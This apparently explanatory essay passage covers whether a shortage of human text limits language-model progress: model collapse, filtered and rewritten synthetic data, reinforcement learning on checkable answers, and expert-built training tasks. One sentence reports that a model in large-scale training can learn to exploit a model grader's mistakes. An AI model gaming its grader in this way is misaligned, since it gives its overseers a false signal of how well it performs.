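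Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the one-third mixture above, the error stops growing, as the optimists claim, but never goes away, as the pessimists claim. For the data wall, it matters more how a model trained on such a mixture compares with one trained on the human text alone. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data cannot by itself make models better from one round to the next. Synthetic text can substitute for new human writing only if it adds something useful that the model would not otherwise have learned.

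### Checks and filters

A person or a better model can add new information by rejecting bad output. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, with an outside checker removing the poor images. The digits ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the images degenerated. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated checking pulls the learner toward the checker's beliefs. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse, and a checker that shares the generator's bias will not correct it.

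Even a crude filter can preserve some variety. *No Model Required* (2026) scored the complexity of each synthetic text by looking for repeated stretches, without a language model, and used the scores to choose training examples. By the sixth generation, models trained on filtered text had a 30 percent larger vocabulary than those trained on unfiltered text and produced 42 percent more distinct three-word sequences.

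Flaws in a model's skills can also compound, as the footnote predicted, but developers can target them with new material. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic math problems improved in some areas where it was already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse in some where it was weak, such as algebra. They then had models write problems directed at their own weaknesses, with a stronger model correcting the answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.9 percent on four tests, compared with 71.9 percent after training on human data and 71.1 percent before either kind of training. The stronger model supplied much of the outside information, so the model being trained did not improve entirely by itself.

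Developers also have to deal with synthetic text they did not seek out, because the web is filling up with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on the models of the same name, describes filters that remove "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. The section on training data does not give the amount removed. At least one leading developer therefore took the risk seriously enough to act on it and considered filtering a workable response.

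Such filters let some nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked at Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. The study searched two portions of FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, for 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured. It found one, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5 percent confidence. One page among more than 443 million documents will not damage a model, but it shows that a filter for language or surface quality cannot detect whether a page makes sense.

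### Three kinds of synthetic data

People use "synthetic data" for at least three things, and the footnote's argument applies to them to different degrees.

- **Invented text.** A developer gives a model a topic and asks for a textbook chapter or a story. Everything in the result comes from the model, so the argument applies in full. JustisMills had this kind in mind when he wrote of "making up fake human-created text".
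- **Rewritten human text.** The model turns a web page into, say, a clear encyclopedia article. The facts come from the page and the wording from the model. Verbal habits can still build up, because each model learns its style partly from the last one's rewriting. Factual errors have less chance to, provided that developers go back to the human originals each time.
- **Checked output.** The model attempts a problem many times, and a program keeps only the attempts with the right answer. Wrong answers cannot spread this way, but anything the program doesn't test for can. A correct solution with "fiddle dee dee" in every line would pass.

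### Meta's mixture study

The largest published comparison of invented and rewritten text is Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using over 100,000 GPU hours. The human text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote some of it, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote new "textbooks" on topics drawn from the web pages. The researchers trained models on each kind of text alone and on mixtures, then measured how well the models predicted human text from a range of other sources.

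Models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from ordinary web text. But with a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text, they reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not. A finer search found that the best share of rewritten text was about 30 percent, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent for small models and datasets.

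Larger models did not reliably produce better training text. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model's rewrites were no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and those in an encyclopedia style were worse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about collapse. Researchers had earlier reported that a small model trained on children's stories could collapse when as little as 1 percent of its training data was synthetic. Here, a third of the training text was synthetic, and the models improved. Kang and colleagues did see something like the predicted damage with textbooks, which fits the idea that invented text is riskier.

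However, the study tested only one generation, in which new models trained on synthetic text written by the Mistral model. In the "fiddle dee dee" example, the phrase is only 1.17 times too common at that point, so a result like Meta's could not show whether the overuse keeps growing. The comparison with unfiltered web pages may also overstate the benefit of rewriting. The study likens the encyclopedia style to aggressive filtering, and leading developers already filter their text heavily, so the speedup might well be smaller against a cleaner baseline. Synthetic text also became less attractive as models grew, and the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger than those in the study.

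### Rewriting instead of repeating

Developers were already using rewritten text in large models by then. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025), which treats rewriting as an alternative to repeating scarce, high-quality text. The developers took an early version of the model and trained it on the same encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

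- ten passes over the original text: 23.76 percent correct
- one rewritten version, with ten passes over it: 27.39 percent
- ten different rewritten versions, with one pass over each: 28.94 percent

Rewriting the text once produced most of the gain, and using ten versions instead of one added only about a point and a half. This suggests that the text's new form mattered more than its variety, though the comparison covers a single test and does not cleanly separate the two effects.

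For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote long documents piece by piece in different styles and compared each version with its source to catch changes in meaning. It turned mathematical texts into study notes and translated others into English. It rewrote each collection at most twice, compared with ten versions in the experiment. In its report, Moonshot calls the use of synthetic data for continued scaling an open research question, with factual errors and unintended toxicity among the difficulties. Others have since made synthetic text a standard part of their training data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, lists it as one of the four main sources of a training set of 20.7 trillion tokens.

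Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford tested the limits of rewriting in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, along with up to 32 rewritten versions of each document. With 32 versions, the models predicted unseen web text as well as if they had trained on 1.48 times as much human text, and further versions seemed unlikely to add much. Joining the same rewrites to the original in one long "megadoc" raised the figure to 1.64. Another kind of megadoc, in which a model inserted explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, raised it to 1.80. Its advantage over simple rewriting was still growing at 32 insertions per document.

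An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the synthetic text, and it had been trained on far more than the experiment's 200 million tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model's knowledge, a benefit that a frontier company could not get from its own best model. Kim and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all of the improvement, partly because more capable student models gained more from the synthetic text. If the 1.80 multiplier held at full scale, it would support about 3.2 times as much compute under the Chinchilla rule, or roughly nine months of growth at the recent pace.

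## Training on answers that can be checked

AlphaZero can improve by playing against itself because every game has a result. When a way of playing tends to win, the training program makes it more likely. As JustisMills objected in his footnote, a text predictor has no such signal of victory, because it "wins" only by guessing what a person wrote next.

He was right about prediction, but developers can train a model toward a different goal after pretraining, as a commenter had pointed out under the April post. JustisMills replied that human feedback was even scarcer than human text. That is a good answer if people have to judge every response, but it doesn't cover tasks that a program can score. Another commenter linked to research in which language models improved by playing adversarial word games against themselves.

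A commenter on the June post proposed using a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, to make a model superhuman at mathematics through self-play. Researchers had run a handful of experiments, but the commenter knew of no attempt on a huge scale. Because a proof either passes or fails, a proof assistant provides the kind of signal that the footnote described as missing.

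### How the training works

OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, three months after the June post. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training program rewards the successful ones. Accuracy also rose with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but gave few details of the method.

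The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic without showing it any worked solutions. The training repeated four steps:

1. The model attempts a question 16 times, each time writing out its working and a final answer.
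2. A program checks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The checker looks only at the result, so the model can reach it in any way that works. The weight of each attempt is

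(its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes it less likely. If only one attempt had been right, its weight would have been 2.65, because a correct answer gets more weight when fewer attempts succeed.

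If every attempt in a group is wrong, each reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. With groups of 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will fail every attempt in about 85 percent of groups, and a model that never solves it has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore still needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining that model requires text.

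DeepSeek's model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 rounds of training, and its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so for the main release DeepSeek added thousands of more readable examples and several more stages of training.

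However, the base model's pretraining text already contained plenty of reasoning, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues also noticed that some web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to check its work, or it may have strengthened a habit learned from that text.

### Creating ability or drawing it out

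If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things the base model can already do, then the supply of text still limits the model's abilities, because it limits the base model's. *Slowdown After 2028* raised this possibility in May 2025, citing an experiment in which training on 1,000 written examples of reasoning brought models to a level comparable with reinforcement learning. If so few examples are enough, the base models probably had most of the ability already.

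The post also relied on a study from Tsinghua University. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, known as *pass@k*, is

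1 − (1 − p)^k.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score while leaving it able to solve fewer problems. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 70 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average on a single attempt rises from 5 percent to 35 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model will solve only one.

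Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. (For programming and images, the base models had already had some other training before reinforcement learning.) On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions clearly beat its base model however many attempts each had.

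*Slowdown After 2028* took the result to mean that the base model's score over hundreds of attempts might be an upper limit for reinforcement learning. It called such a limit "crippling" because base models fail many important tasks even with 400 attempts. Yue and colleagues were more cautious, describing only current methods and leaving open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base. They also suggested that models might learn new things by acting in an environment over many turns.

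For long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it will finish 36 percent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but no practical number of attempts would let the base model match it. A test on short problems with a few hundred attempts would miss most of this difference.

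Later studies disagreed about what reinforcement learning adds. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe one reply arguing that it combines skills from pretraining into new ones, and another that found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and outright failure on others. They studied this in chess, where they could calculate the probability a model gave to every legal move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

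On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model favored. Accuracy on a single attempt improved throughout, while the larger models' results over 16 attempts barely changed. So reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences, because it can promote correct moves that the base model almost never makes. But the results don't show a model learning moves that the base model would never have made.

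Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. Using a formula fitted to all their runs, they estimated the best share at about 20 percent for budgets suited to a 50-million-parameter model and 28 percent for budgets suited to a 680-million-parameter model. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and the number of tokens mattered more than the number of parameters. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same benefits from longer pretraining, though the researchers did not look for the best split for that model. These runs used millions of times less compute than a frontier model. If the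 pattern holds at full scale, a shortage of text would also reduce the returns from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also used unusually little compute when it started. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9 percent to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pretraining. In OpenAI's charts for o1, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute, so some of the rapid early progress probably came from starting with very little, which companies can't do again.

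### Whether progress slowed

AI progress sped up after JustisMills published the post in June 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the post came out, the best model was GPT-4o, at 128.8, less than three points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Two years later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models.

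That comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also had newer base models and more computing time for each answer. A cleaner comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 chatbot and its R1 reasoning model, which started from the same base model and came out less than a month apart. R1 scored 6.6 points higher with no new pretraining, which is more than a year of progress at the slower rate. Some of the gain comes from R1's longer answers, which make it more expensive to use.

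The timing is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1 came out and two months before JustisMills wrote that the trend might be about to bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. But those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure uses unusual machine-learning problems, which a model gets five tries to solve without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

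JustisMills could still have been right that text was holding models back. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), the research organization Forethought judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Nobody can observe how models would have progressed with more text, and Forethought does not estimate how much faster that progress would have been. Still, its judgment fits both the slowdown in pretraining and the rise in the index.

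### The shortage moves to tasks

The rules of chess give AlphaZero a way to score its games and an endless supply of new positions. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives language models a way to score their output, but somebody still has to find or write the problems. DeepSeek's run used about 208,000 questions and went through them 1.6 times. That is a tiny number compared with trillions of tokens of text, but each question needed an answer or a set of tests that a program could use to check the response, and had to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes.

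Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage:

- **Quantity:** too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles or programming tasks of a given difficulty.
- **Quality:** too few good examples of skills that the data already covers, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard problems.
- **Coverage:** no data on some skills at all. A developer might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but no record of how anyone built them.

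JustisMills wrote about a shortage of high-quality text. Reinforcement learning eases that shortage because a model can produce any number of attempts at a problem, and a checker picks out the good ones. It does much less to widen the range of tasks that the training data covers. Forethought thinks that what models learn this way still carries over only weakly to other kinds of work. If that continues, automating AI research might require separate training tasks for most parts of the job, including judging which experiments are worth running.

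Good checkers are also scarce. Guo and colleagues avoided using another model to grade reasoning problems because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. They had no dependable automatic test for good writing, so for such tasks they used human-labeled examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Software engineering can be checked, but the checks took so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on it, and R1 improved only modestly in that area.

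Companies have responded by paying experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, has moved from crowdsourced work to credentialed specialists, and the startup Mechanize turns complex real-world software into training tasks. This approach gets harder as models near the experts' level, since people cannot demonstrate skills they don't have. Forethought expects that to slow progress but not stop it, because writing a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

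In *A Stargate for Data*, named after OpenAI's giant data-center project, willdepue makes the largest forecast of this demand. He estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and predicts they will pay more than $100 billion a year by 2030. The mathematics and coding problems that made the first reasoning models possible were freely available online, he writes, but companies are quickly running out of hard ones. He thinks models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields.

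His estimate of current spending leaves out the companies' own data projects, and the forecast is mostly an argument that data deserves as much investment as computing power. He calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but going from $7 billion to $100 billion is about fourteenfold growth, so spending would have to nearly double every year for four years. The data may also be hard to buy. A commenter on the essay pointed out that businesses with valuable private records have good reasons to keep them, and some publishers now regret their deals with OpenAI. Forethought suggests that a company could let a developer train a model on its records for the company's exclusive use, which would keep the knowledge from competitors but slow learning across the industry.

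The forecast also assumes that models will keep needing far more examples than people do. willdepue considers this the safest assumption, because finding methods that need much less data is slow and unpredictable. Forethought expects AI systems to find such methods once they do most AI research themselves, but concedes it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they did a few years ago.
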